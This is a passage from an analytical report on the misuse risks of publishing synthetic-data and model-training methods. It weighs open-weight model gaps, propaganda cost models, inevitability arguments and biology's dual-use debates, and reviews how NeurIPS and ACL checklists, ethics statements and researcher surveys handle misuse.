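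The same work warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, since people can modify a model afterwards. Synthetic-data methods have a similar problem, because a published method works better whenever someone releases a better teacher or student model. Over half of the improvement from Prompt2Model to ReBase on the Japanese coding task came from a newer student model. An author's judgment that a method is harmless may therefore be correct for today's models but wrong in two years.

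### The case that a new method adds little

A harmful actor who wants a model to write or sort text can ask an existing one. This takes minutes and requires no training data, fine-tuning or test set. If a hosted model refuses, the person can download an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Most of the recorded misuse of language models involved one of these two methods.

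The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had given Kimi 55 points, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

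Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *Open-weight models*, the group's running list of findings, reports that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Public tests may overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because some developers have trained on the questions. The gap can also be very small on a particular subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below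 the company's best closed model in August 2025.

The difference between a lag of three months and one of ten matters little for most of the misuses discussed here. A scammer, for example, needs only a model that is good enough. In 2024, GPT-4o already recognised sexist tweets better than a classifier trained on human labels. Someone who wants privacy doesn't need to train a model either, because they can run an existing one on their own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

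Better open-weight models reduce what a new training method adds, because they can, without further training, do more of the jobs that once required a specialised model. But they also make the method more useful to anyone who still wants a specialised model. A better open-weight teacher writes better examples, no provider can refuse the request, and a better student needs fewer examples. Which effect is larger depends on the job. The method adds almost nothing if the downloaded model already does the job well and cheaply enough. But if that model can do the job but costs too much to run on every post or message, a better teacher can supply the examples a harmful actor needs to train a cheaper one.

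### Bulk, privacy and permanence

People who think a new method does add risk can point to three advantages of a small student model: it is cheap to run in bulk, no provider can monitor how it is used, and nobody can withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues list the last two among five distinctive properties of open-weight models. The other three are wider access, greater freedom to customise, and the ability to run on the user's own hardware.

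Any downloaded open-weight model offers privacy and permanence, even before further training. These are advantages over a hosted model, whose provider can close a user's account. They are reasons to worry about releasing models, but they add little to the case against releasing a training method when good open-weight models are already available.

However, a student model is much cheaper to run than a large open-weight model. Suppose an agency wants to check 100 million posts a day, each 100 tokens long including the instructions. At Kimi's price of $2 per million input tokens, reading them would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. The passenger-distress detector was less than a thousandth the size of the general model it roughly matched, and a student of that size could do the work for a small fraction of the price.

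A gang that sends 10,000 messages a day, also of 100 tokens each, would pay about $10 a day for the text at Kimi's output price, so it has little to gain from a cheaper model. The savings go mostly to actors operating on a very large scale, and many of those, such as states, could already afford annotators and engineers. The method would make the biggest difference to actors with a lot of text to process and little money. A private surveillance company or a large fraud operation might be in this position, but there is no good evidence of how many such actors exist.

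### A cost model of propaganda

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives a detailed estimate of what a language model is worth to a harmful actor for one kind of misuse, writing propaganda posts for social media. The calculation starts with a person who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, so each post costs *w/L*. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations. These gave an average cost of 44 cents a post.

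In the alternative, a language model writes drafts and a person accepts or rejects them. The reviewer works α times as fast as a writer, each draft costs *c* dollars in computing, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable. The cost of one usable post is then:

(*w*/α*L* + *c*) / *p*

Computing costs so little compared with labour that using the model saves money roughly whenever α, the share of usable drafts, is greater than 1/*p*. If people review drafts six times as fast as they write, for instance, slightly more than one draft in six must be usable. Musser did not know the true values, so he drew thousands of random combinations from plausible ranges. On average, the model began to save money when about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. At 75 per cent, a propagandist would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

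Musser then asked whether training a custom model would save money. Training one from scratch, for an assumed $4.6 million, was worthwhile only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts, even if every draft was usable. Musser concluded that even states had little economic reason to do this for propaganda. The alternative was to fine-tune an existing open-weight model for $600 and get usable drafts 85 per cent of the time. If a hosted model was equally good but its provider caught one misuse in every thousand outputs, the fine-tuned model became cheaper after about 130,000 posts.

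The $600 matches the total cost of Alpaca, most of which went on synthetic data, so the cost model also gives a rough estimate of what such data are worth to a propagandist. If human-written examples had cost a hundred times as much as the synthetic ones, the total would have been about $50,000, and the break-even point would have risen in proportion, to almost 11 million posts. Musser gives figures for ten countries, and only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than that from the accounts that Twitter exposed between 2018 and 2021. Synthetic data may therefore have made fine-tuning worthwhile for many more campaigns. But that saving has already happened. Cutting the cost from $600 to $60 would save another $540, and a campaign of 10 million posts would still spend about $1.4 million, nearly all of it on reviewers.

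Several of Musser's inputs have changed since 2023:

- **Price.** GPT-4 then cost $60 per million output tokens, and Willison gives Kimi's price as $10. The text of a 40-token post has fallen from about a quarter of a cent to 0.04 cents, not counting any reasoning that the model writes first. This hardly affects the results, because labour dominated the cost.
- **Quality.** Newer models probably produce usable posts more often, and some propagandists may no longer review them at all. Without reviewers, even a model that cost $4.6 million would become cheaper than human writers after 10.7 million posts. A downloaded model can work without reviewers too, however, so this is no reason to train one.
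- **Alternatives.** Musser estimated that a provider's monitoring could cost a propagandist up to $3.5 million over 10 million posts if there was no other model to switch to. With an open-weight model 90 per cent as good, the figure fell below $250,000. The gap between open-weight and closed models is now small, so monitoring probably deters propagandists even less.

The model leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience, which may exceed the cost of writing. It also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest option, which Musser doubted. Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology existed. He suggested that propagandists respond more when tools become easier to use than when they become more capable. If so, a method that removes the need for expertise could change their behaviour even though it saves them almost no money. This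 is a better argument for concern about tools like Prompt2Model than any estimate of the price of data.

### "This genie's out of the bottle"

Some developers accept that their software will help people do harm but argue that the harm would happen without them. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, often heard this argument when they interviewed eleven people who developed, supported or used an open-source deepfake tool. Viswanathan and colleagues cited this study for their worry about unskilled malicious users. The project's leaders opposed pornography made without consent and banned people who asked for help making it. But many of those interviewed thought further development was inevitable because the original face-swapping code was already widely available. The tool was probably used in an attempt to influence an election,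 and one leader said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another app.

They had a point, because other face-swapping tools existed. Similarly, in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a French group published similar results anyway. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy.

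However, the people in the deepfake project sometimes believed that their choices did make a difference. Its leaders refused to help would-be pornographers because they thought refusing would discourage them. One participant thought that technical restrictions would stop a lot of misuse, though not by very good programmers. Others thought that the effort needed to make a realistic deepfake kept some people with bad intentions away. If so, reducing the effort lets some of them in, even when other tools are available. Some participants also said that stopping their work would only delay the technology, but a delay can give platforms and lawmakers useful time to prepare. These are the beliefs of eleven people about users they mostly never met, but later research on downloadable deepfake models suggests that those who worried about ease of use were right.

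The inevitability argument can also hold for each project without holding for all of them together. Suppose that building a specialised model costs $10,000, and that ten groups each publish a method that cuts the cost by a fifth. With all ten methods, the cost falls to about $1,070. Without any one of them, it would be about $1,340. Each group can truthfully say that its own method saves a harmful actor only about $270, yet together the methods save almost $9,000. If the ten methods are interchangeable, each group can even say that withholding its method would change nothing, although the cost would have stayed at $10,000 if all ten had withheld theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that small increases in risk from open-weight models can add up to a large one, even if each release seems acceptable on its own.

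In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) conclude that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore how likely someone else is to publish, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For the same reason, they recommend judging a line of research rather than a single paper. GPT-2's text was hard to steer, so some people dismissed its danger, but later work soon began to make steering easier.

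This rule has a drawback when other researchers do not follow it. A group that withholds a useful method while NVIDIA gives away a similar toolkit denies some users its benefits and protects hardly anyone. The rule works best where a conference, a funder or a few leading laboratories can get many researchers to act together. Synthetic-data research has no such coordinator, because universities, start-ups and large companies in many countries all publish methods.

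Even so, inevitability is a weaker reason to publish than people who cite it suppose, because it reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the harm. If another group would soon have published the same method, harmful actors would have had it anyway, but so would hospitals and charities. Considering what the whole field should do does not automatically favour secrecy, because ten methods that together cut the cost of a model by almost 90 per cent do so for legitimate users too.

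### Putting the gains and harms into one sum

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not enough for deciding whether to release something. It offers no way to trade risks against benefits, ignores what society loses when a developer does not release a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Premise 5, that the help outweighs the harm, needs some such trade. In its simplest form:

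**net value = (added legitimate users × average gain) − (added harmful actors × average harm)**

The added good or harm is whatever would not have happened without the method. If people would have built a model anyway, only the extra good or harm the method lets them do counts.

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for a synthetic-data method. Suppose a method lets 10,000 legitimate users gain $2,000 each, or $20 million in total, and lets 20 harmful actors do $500,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. Publishing it would then have a net benefit of $10 million. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

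| Assumption (all figures invented) | Gains | Harms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful actors do $500,000 of harm each | $20 million | $10 million | +$10 million |
| One of the 20 does $50 million of harm instead | $20 million | $59.5 million | −$39.5 million |
| 90% of users and 90% of harmful actors would have managed without the method | $2 million | $1 million | +$1 million |
| 95% of users but only 50% of harmful actors would have managed without it | $1 million | $5 million | −$4 million |

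A single actor can make the total negative with far less than $50 million of harm. If the other 19 are unchanged, anything above $10.5 million is enough. If the $50 million case is only a possibility, the expected value turns negative once its probability exceeds about 20 per cent. The number of users on each side is therefore a poor guide to whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Legitimate users outnumber harmful actors by 500 to 1 in every version of the example except the last, where the ratio is 50 to 1.

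How much the $50 million actor should count depends on premise 3. An organisation able to do that much harm often has the skilled staff and money to build its model without the new method, in which case it does not belong in the sum. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Such actors will usually do less damage than a state, but a small gang whose scam works on one victim can repeat it on thousands, especially if it uses a model to hold the conversations.

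The bottom two rows of the table show why claims that a method "adds little" cannot settle the matter either. The total benefit and total harm both shrink, but which is larger changes only if one side has better alternatives than the other. A charity that is free to share its messages can pay for brief use of a hosted model, whereas a fraudster may lose access to one. This would make a private student model relatively more valuable to the fraudster. But a hospital bound by privacy law also needs a private model, and it cannot break the law to avoid that need. There are probably far more hospitals than fraudsters in that position, but this is a guess.

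### When publication helps defenders more

Publication can also reduce misuse if it helps the people who defend against it, an effect the sum above leaves out. Shevlane and Dafoe worked out when this is likely. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can understand and apply it. They ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to put into use.

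Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the manufacturer can usually fix it within weeks and then protect everyone with an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had used this reasoning to justify publishing text generators, but thought it fit AI poorly. People who misuse AI often exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. No software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices, and they would lose something valuable if they stopped. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research increases misuse more than it prevents it "in a significant fraction of cases". They considered only misuse, so research that increases it overall may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

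Even in software, defenders now have less of an advantage than they did in 2020. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

For synthetic data, the balance depends on who does the defending:

- **Spam and abuse on large platforms.** A platform can train a filter on synthetic examples and protect all its users at once, so a solution exists and is easy to put into use. But large platforms employ many AI researchers, who would probably have found the method themselves. Publication helps smaller forums more.
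- **Scams in private conversations.** A detector would have to read people's private messages, and would sometimes accuse honest people. Shevlane and Dafoe raise the same difficulty about detecting faked voices in telephone calls.
- **Censorship and surveillance.** The people at risk cannot inspect the classifier or change it, and knowing how its owner trained it gives them little protection. Publication here mostly helps the attacker, if it helps anyone.

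Publishing a detector can help attackers, who can test their messages against it and keep the ones that get through. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news, articles that had passed a detector were harder for that detector to recognise, unless it was trained on many of those articles.

Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a publication's central idea matters most to experts who had nearly thought of it themselves, while finished code and easy tools matter most to people with little skill. This suggests publishing the idea but not the tool when unskilled attackers are the main worry. Withholding the tool offers less protection in 2026 than it used to, because a coding agent such as Claude Code can build a data-generation pipeline from a description.

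### What biology's experience suggests

Biologists have argued for longer than AI researchers about whether to publish work that could cause great harm. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. People feared that someone might use the same technique on smallpox. The United States later set up an advisory board on what it calls "dual use research of concern", which is work whose results someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

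In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose applying this category to language models. They compare Alpaca to the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, a catalogue of standard components that made it easier for amateurs to engineer living things. In both cases, simple, cheap building blocks let more people do the work, so more people could misuse it. The paper also adapts the advisory board's seven warning signs to AI. One of the board's signs is that an experiment lets a germ infect new kinds of host, and the paper's equivalent is a fall in cost that lets new kinds of people misuse a model. An easier synthetic-data method would show this sign almost by definition.

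The comparison is weaker for the size of the harm. An engineered virus can spread by itself and kill people with no connection to the experiment, whereas someone has to run a student model, and each scam needs a victim who responds. A single biology experiment may also account for most of the danger, while synthetic-data methods mostly make small improvements on one another. A rule that delays an alarming paper for review may therefore suit biology, but it would do little when the risk is spread across many papers that each add a modest improvement.

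Biology also shows how hard it is to weigh risks against benefits. In 2012, two groups published experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. They justified the work as a protection for public health, but other scientists disputed both the benefit and the risk. Restrictions on publication lasted a few months, while a freeze on US government funding continued until 2017. Researchers who had earlier reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus first described their motive as historical curiosity, and added the benefit to public health late in the revision of their paper. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that experts cannot agree on the risks and benefits of such work, and that the analysis can be manipulated. In both influenza cases, the researchers themselves argued for the benefit, as researchers do when they write an ethics statement for their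 own synthetic-data method.

The American guidelines also asked scientists to consider outcomes that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis say that working biologists could not apply such language and that the recommendations had little lasting effect on science. They add that governments could influence biology through its funding, but that private companies pay for most language-model development. They favour the category despite these problems, partly because it would make politicians and researchers take the risks seriously.

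### Who bears the harm

The sum adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are, and better numbers would not fix that. In the invented example, the $10 million of harm could be 20,000 people losing $500 each or 200 people losing $50,000 each. Both count the same in the sum, but someone who loses $50,000 could also lose their home. Measuring harm in money also makes poor victims count for less, since they have less to steal. And it is hard to put a dollar value on the imprisonment of a dissident whom a classifier identified.

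Most of the people who are harmed also don't benefit, and they never agreed to take the risk. In the example, the users gain enough to compensate every victim and still have $10 million left, but no mechanism exists for paying that compensation. The harm can fall heavily on one group. Nearly all the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues examined in detail targeted women, while all eleven people Widder and colleagues interviewed were men.

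One response is to give severe harms extra weight, or to refuse to publish anything that carries a serious risk of them, however large the total benefit. Under the strictest version of this rule, a small chance of helping a secret police force would outweigh any number of better customer-service systems. But some of the people who would benefit from publication are badly off too. A hospital that cannot afford to label its records may miss patients who need treatment, and speakers of a small language may have no tool that understands them. They did not agree to be harmed by secrecy either. A rule that protects the worst-off therefore has to compare the people publication would harm most with the people secrecy would harm most, and for a general method nobody knows in advance who they will be.

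## What do venues require, and how much thought do researchers give to misuse?

The researchers who develop a general method usually decide whether to publish it, though nobody can tell in advance whom it will harm. Conferences can make them think about misuse before they publish by asking questions that every author must answer. The main machine learning and NLP conferences ask such questions, but they seldom treat a poor answer as a reason to reject a paper, and many authors answer in a few words or not at all.

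### The rules at NeurIPS and the ACL conferences

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a 16-question checklist and rejects papers that omit it without reviewing them. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each question and add a sentence or two of explanation. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with accepted papers. In general, "No" and "N/A" are not grounds for rejection. In its guidelines for reviewers of dataset and evaluation papers, NeurIPS (2026) adds that authors should be rewarded, not punished, for being open about possible harm.

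Two of the 16 questions bear most directly on misuse. Authors state whether they discuss their work's positive and negative effects on society, which could include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, and whether they describe safeguards for any data or models they release that carry a high risk of misuse. The safeguards question does not mention methods, so researchers who publish only a method for generating data can truthfully answer "N/A", even if the method might be useful to a fraudster. NeurIPS defines "N/A" here as meaning that the paper "poses no such risks", and the explanation He and colleagues gave repeats that template wording almost exactly.

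NeurIPS also makes it hard for researchers to submit a paper while withholding a method they think is too dangerous to share. They may keep their code private, but if they present a new algorithm, they should make clear how to reproduce it.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for NLP, reviews conference papers through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review, whose checklist asks every author, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Authors who answer "No" should explain why, but a "No" is not grounds for rejection. Editors can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to give explanations or fill in the checklist misleadingly. Since EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's largest conferences, the completed checklists of accepted papers have been public. ACL Rolling Review hopes that authors will think more carefully when they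 know others will see their answers (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

Both NeurIPS and the ACL include "improving the efficiency and accessibility" of the technology among the ways authors might reduce harm. An author could therefore present an easier data-generation method as a remedy. A more efficient or accessible method can reduce harms such as energy use or unequal access, but it makes little sense as a remedy for deliberate misuse, because it may also help people who intend harm.

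### Is a data-generation method "generic"?

NeurIPS expects authors to point out a harmful use only if there is "a direct path" to it. For example, authors who improve the quality of generative models can reasonably note that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but authors who present a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not note that it could help people train deepfake models faster. A method for generating training data falls somewhere between these two cases.

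There is a good case for calling a synthetic-data toolkit generic, because the same toolkit can produce data for sorting complaints, finding passengers in distress or spotting a government's critics, and the user decides which. Its authors usually know no more about fraud or censorship than the inventor of a training algorithm does. If every general advance needed a misuse warning, authors would soon repeat the same one and readers would learn to skip it.

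But the NeurIPS example of a faster training algorithm is about speed, and easier data generation may also change who can build a model. A faster algorithm mainly helps people who already train models, and they still need data and a suitable model to use it. Prompt2Model was meant for people who do not train models. It supplies the training examples and most of the expertise, so someone who wants to do harm with it needs little more than a description of the task. Some generated data, such as the misinformation that worried Davidson and colleagues, are also harmful in themselves, which is close to the NeurIPS example of a better generative model.

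Each argument holds for some papers. Researchers who find a way to reduce duplicates in generated data have improved one component and could reasonably claim the exemption. Researchers who release a tool that turns a plain description into a trained model should not claim it, because the tool leaves a harmful user little to do. A useful test is how many steps and how much skill it would take to turn the release into a working harmful model. By this test, a technique can stop being generic when somebody packages it with the remaining steps, which coding agents have made much easier.

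Other rules at the same conferences contain no such exemption. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers includes a code of ethics, under which researchers should say whether their approach could facilitate fraud, harassment or hate speech. On the checklist, authors must state whether their research conforms to this code "in every respect". Researchers who present a generic method may therefore be free to leave out a possible use in fraud under one question but not under another. The ACL encourages researchers who do foundational work to discuss risks if they see a path to any application, positive or negative. Most data-generation papers recommend their methods for practical use, so their authors do see such a path.

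*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes software that turns a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", into a varied group of invented people. Developers could use them to test an AI product on many kinds of customer. The software works for any setting, so it is as general as most data-generation toolkits, but it still has an obvious misuse because its output is close to the fake profiles that NeurIPS lists as a harm. The researchers acknowledge "dual-use risks" in their conclusion and discuss the effects on society in an appendix. They also plan to release their best-performing code.

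### What researchers write

In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) built a collection called EthiCon from 1,580 ethics statements, 480 from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023. They searched about 8,000 papers in the ACL's online archive for headings such as "Ethics Statement", so roughly one paper in five had a statement that the search could find. Most of the 2023 statements contained disclaimers, typically that the work raised no ethical concerns, that the authors had paid annotators fairly, or that they followed the ACL's code of ethics. Over a third of the papers named no ethical issue. Among the rest, misuse was one of the most common issues, along with bias and privacy.

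Fair pay matters, and a disclaimer can be reasonable, since a study of grammar may raise no issue worth naming. But an author can mention misuse without having considered who might do it or how likely it is. The EthiCon researchers also surveyed 200 people and found that professionals and advanced users worried slightly less about misuse than ordinary users did.

Benotti and Blackburn (2022) asked questions closer to those in the debate over synthetic data. According to Karamolegkou and colleagues, Benotti and Blackburn read 90 statements from the ACL's 2021 conference and recorded whether the authors said who would benefit, who might be harmed, and whether marginalised groups would be harmed disproportionately. An author who answered all three questions would have identified the people whose gains and losses premise 5 compares, but not how large those gains and losses would be.

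The ACL now publishes checklists, which has made a larger study possible. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 of them from EMNLP 2025. Of the 1,809 main-track papers, 53 per cent did not report discussing potential risks. That is about 960 papers, but the study counts only 223 explanations for a "No" to this question, so most of the others seem to have answered "N/A", which the ACL, unlike NeurIPS, does not require authors to explain.

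Jinnath and Zhao conclude that these authors dismissed the risks of their work, which goes too far. Some may have thought about risks and found none worth discussing. The question also covers bias, privacy and environmental damage, so the 53 per cent does not measure attention to misuse in particular. Still, there are clear signs of carelessness:

- About one in six of the authors who answered "No" to the question about risks left the explanation blank.
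- In 281 main-track checklists, the answers contradicted each other. An author might deny having used or created any data, code or models, for example, and then report having documented them.
- Some authors who answered "Yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

Across all questions, about 45 per cent of the explanations for a "No" were empty or no longer than ten words. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, since ten words can be enough.

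Many people who download a model never read the paper about it, so the documentation published with the model matters too. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 such documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and studied 265 that discussed ethics. Only about 21 per cent of the 265 mentioned malicious use, usually in a brief list, and the share among all 2,347 must be lower. Most of these mentions were about harmful or offensive text, and fewer than a fifth were about disinformation or propaganda.

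The advice on reducing risk was mostly too vague to act on. Developers often told users to assess the risks of their own application, without explaining how. The makers of Bark, a model that generates speech, did better by also releasing a tool for recognising audio Bark had produced.

A checklist format may encourage superficial answers. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of research on AI and music, found that researchers often omitted an ethics statement or wrote one that did not engage with the consequences of their work. It criticises NeurIPS for putting its question about wider effects in a "long and tedious checklist", which may lead researchers to regard ethics as bureaucracy. It suggests asking for a statement earlier, when authors register their abstracts.

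### What happens when reviewers object

Conferences also rely on reviewers to raise ethical concerns that authors may not disclose. At ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers submitted since 2022. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference's growth may explain part of the increase.

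To find out whether flags changed the research or only the paper, the researchers looked for later public versions of flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the objection, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they described or discussed the issue. Only 76 groups of authors, or 17 per cent, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data.

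Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might never hear of it. The researchers recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper.

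These results need some caution. A flag is often one reviewer's opinion, which may be wrong. The study would also miss anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the largest effect. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview. The flags also covered every kind of ethical concern, including privacy and discrimination, where authors can often change their method. If a reviewer objects that criminals could use a data-generation toolkit, the authors may have no technical fix. They could discuss the risk more honestly, but this study would classify that as mainly a change of wording.

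By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually finished the work. Kaffee and colleagues discuss an alternative called an Ethics and Society Review, in which a board examines research proposals for wider harms, including misuse. Its inventors tested the review and found that it influenced the proposals. A board could ask researchers planning a toolkit whether they need to release every part of it, before they have promised to do so. But it could not foresee much about a project with almost unlimited possible uses.

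### What researchers say when asked

People who write little about misuse may still think about it, and two surveys of NLP researchers asked them directly. Kaffee and colleagues ran theirs from April to June 2022, advertising it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of 256 people who took part, 48 answered every question. Among these:

- 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research.
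- 46 per cent thought about it often or always.
- 37.5 per cent felt positive about the support their institution gave them.

31.8 per cent of respondents said they did nothing to prevent misuse of their own work. Another 22.7 per cent relied mainly on choosing tasks they believed were hard to misuse, which is not an option for researchers whose methods work for almost any task.

The gap between concern and action is plausible, but the numbers are rough. Even with a random sample of 48, the figure of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and this sample was not random. People interested in misuse were more likely to finish a survey about it, so the true level of concern was probably lower, although not everyone who finished was sympathetic. One respondent wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Nearly all respondents were based in Europe or North America. The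 survey ended months before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much researchers think about misuse now.

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how easily people could misuse the tasks they worked on. Practical applications of NLP averaged 4.3, text generation 3.8, general machine-learning methods 3.2, and datasets and evaluation 3.1. Some of these averages may rest on only a few answers, but if they are right, researchers worry less about general methods and data than about finished applications, much as NeurIPS does.

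Van Miltenburg surveyed a mailing list for natural language generation researchers in October 2024, after the ACL's executive board had asked its special interest groups to report on dual use. Of the 400 to 500 people on the list, 23 answered. He did not ask about their jobs or experience, or count how many raised each issue. The survey is useful as a collection of concerns and objections, but it cannot show how common they are. Seven respondents said some research topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, and their examples included military applications and persuasive text for manipulation.

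### Eight questions for an imagined toolkit

Kaffee and colleagues turned responses to their survey into eight questions that conferences could add to existing checklists. The ACL's current checklist includes a question about intended use, similar to the first of the eight, but has a single broad question about risks in place of the next four.

The table applies the eight questions to an imaginary toolkit. A university group has written software that takes a description of any text task, uses a teacher model to write training examples, and fine-tunes a small student model on them. The group plans to release the code under an open licence.

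| Question, in shortened form | The group's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Did you state the intended use? | Yes. It is for people who need a small language model but have little labelled data. |
| 2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes. An agency could train a model to pick out its critics' posts. |
| 3. Could it have a military application? | Yes. An army could use it to sort intercepted messages. |
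| 4. Could it be used to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups? | Yes. A censor could build a filter for a minority's political speech. |
| 5. Could it be used to manipulate people, for example through disinformation? | Yes. A propagandist could train a model to write with a particular slant. |
| 6. Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Partly. A university lawyer advised on the licence, but an open licence cannot keep harmful users out. |
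| 7. Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse? | No. The training covered consent and privacy. |
| 8. Did your institution's ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? | No. The board reviews only research on human participants. |

Answering questions 2 to 5 requires the group to think of particular misuses, which is more than most disclaimers require. But the group would give the same four answers whether the toolkit added almost nothing to existing software or transformed what a small agency could do. Each question would be more informative with a follow-up about marginal risk, such as what an agency could do with this toolkit that it could not already do with a downloaded model.

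Kaffee and colleagues have no separate question about fraud. They left out crime because they thought it was too broad and already covered by their other questions. But fraud is one of the best-documented misuses of language models, and a romance scam doesn't fit well under either oppression or disinformation.

Questions 7 and 8 are more about the university than the toolkit. They might help researchers press for better support, but a small company may have no ethics board to ask. Van Miltenburg notes that this could make stricter conference rules hard for researchers in industry to meet.

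### "Any tool can be misused"

Two of van Miltenburg's respondents saw little point in his questions about harm. One wrote that people could use any technology maliciously, and did not see what was special about language generation. The other compared it to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg replied that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, so they should consider how their work affects society.

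That is a good reason for academics to think about misuse, but it doesn't address the respondents' objection that "could someone misuse this?" is a poor question. The four "Yes" answers in the table suggest that the objection has some merit. A better reply is that tools differ in how much risk they add, and a data-generation toolkit may add some, whereas another hammer design adds almost none.

Another respondent wrote that people who do not want to use AI are not forced to. Van Miltenburg pointed out that they can still suffer from other people's use of it.

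Widder and Nafus (2023), cited by Kaffee and colleagues, make a different criticism. They argue that checklists reflect a view of software as separate modules and shift responsibility away from the people who make it. In the imagined case, the teacher model's developer could say that the toolkit's developers chose how to use the model. The toolkit's developers could say that users choose the task, and the student model's developer could say much the same. Each could complete a checklist honestly without anyone taking responsibility for the finished model. The NeurIPS exemption for generic algorithms divides responsibility in a similar way. Kaffee and colleagues accept that a checklist can only be a starting point for discussion.

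Some division of responsibility is unavoidable, because the person who chooses the task usually knows most about who it could hurt. In cases of deliberate misuse, however, that person intends the harm.

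## What can authors do to reduce the risk without closing access?

Someone who intends harm will not add safeguards to their own model, so any safeguards have to come from other people. Authors who introduce a new method have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A dual-use checklist can prompt them to consider these options but gives little help in choosing among them. Kapania and colleagues write that guidance and good practice have not kept up with the spread of synthetic data.

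### Publishing the paper without the code or data

The mildest restriction is to describe a method but keep the code private. This mainly stops people who could use a finished tool but could not rebuild it from a paper. They might include a small gang with no programmer, but also the charity or clinic the tool was meant for. A state agency can pay someone to rebuild the tool, and coding agents are making rebuilding easier for smaller groups too.

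Withholding the data makes most sense when the data are harmful in themselves. A harasser, for example, could copy abusive comments from a published dataset. If the examples are ordinary and the method is public, withholding them helps less, because anyone with a capable teacher model can easily generate similar ones.

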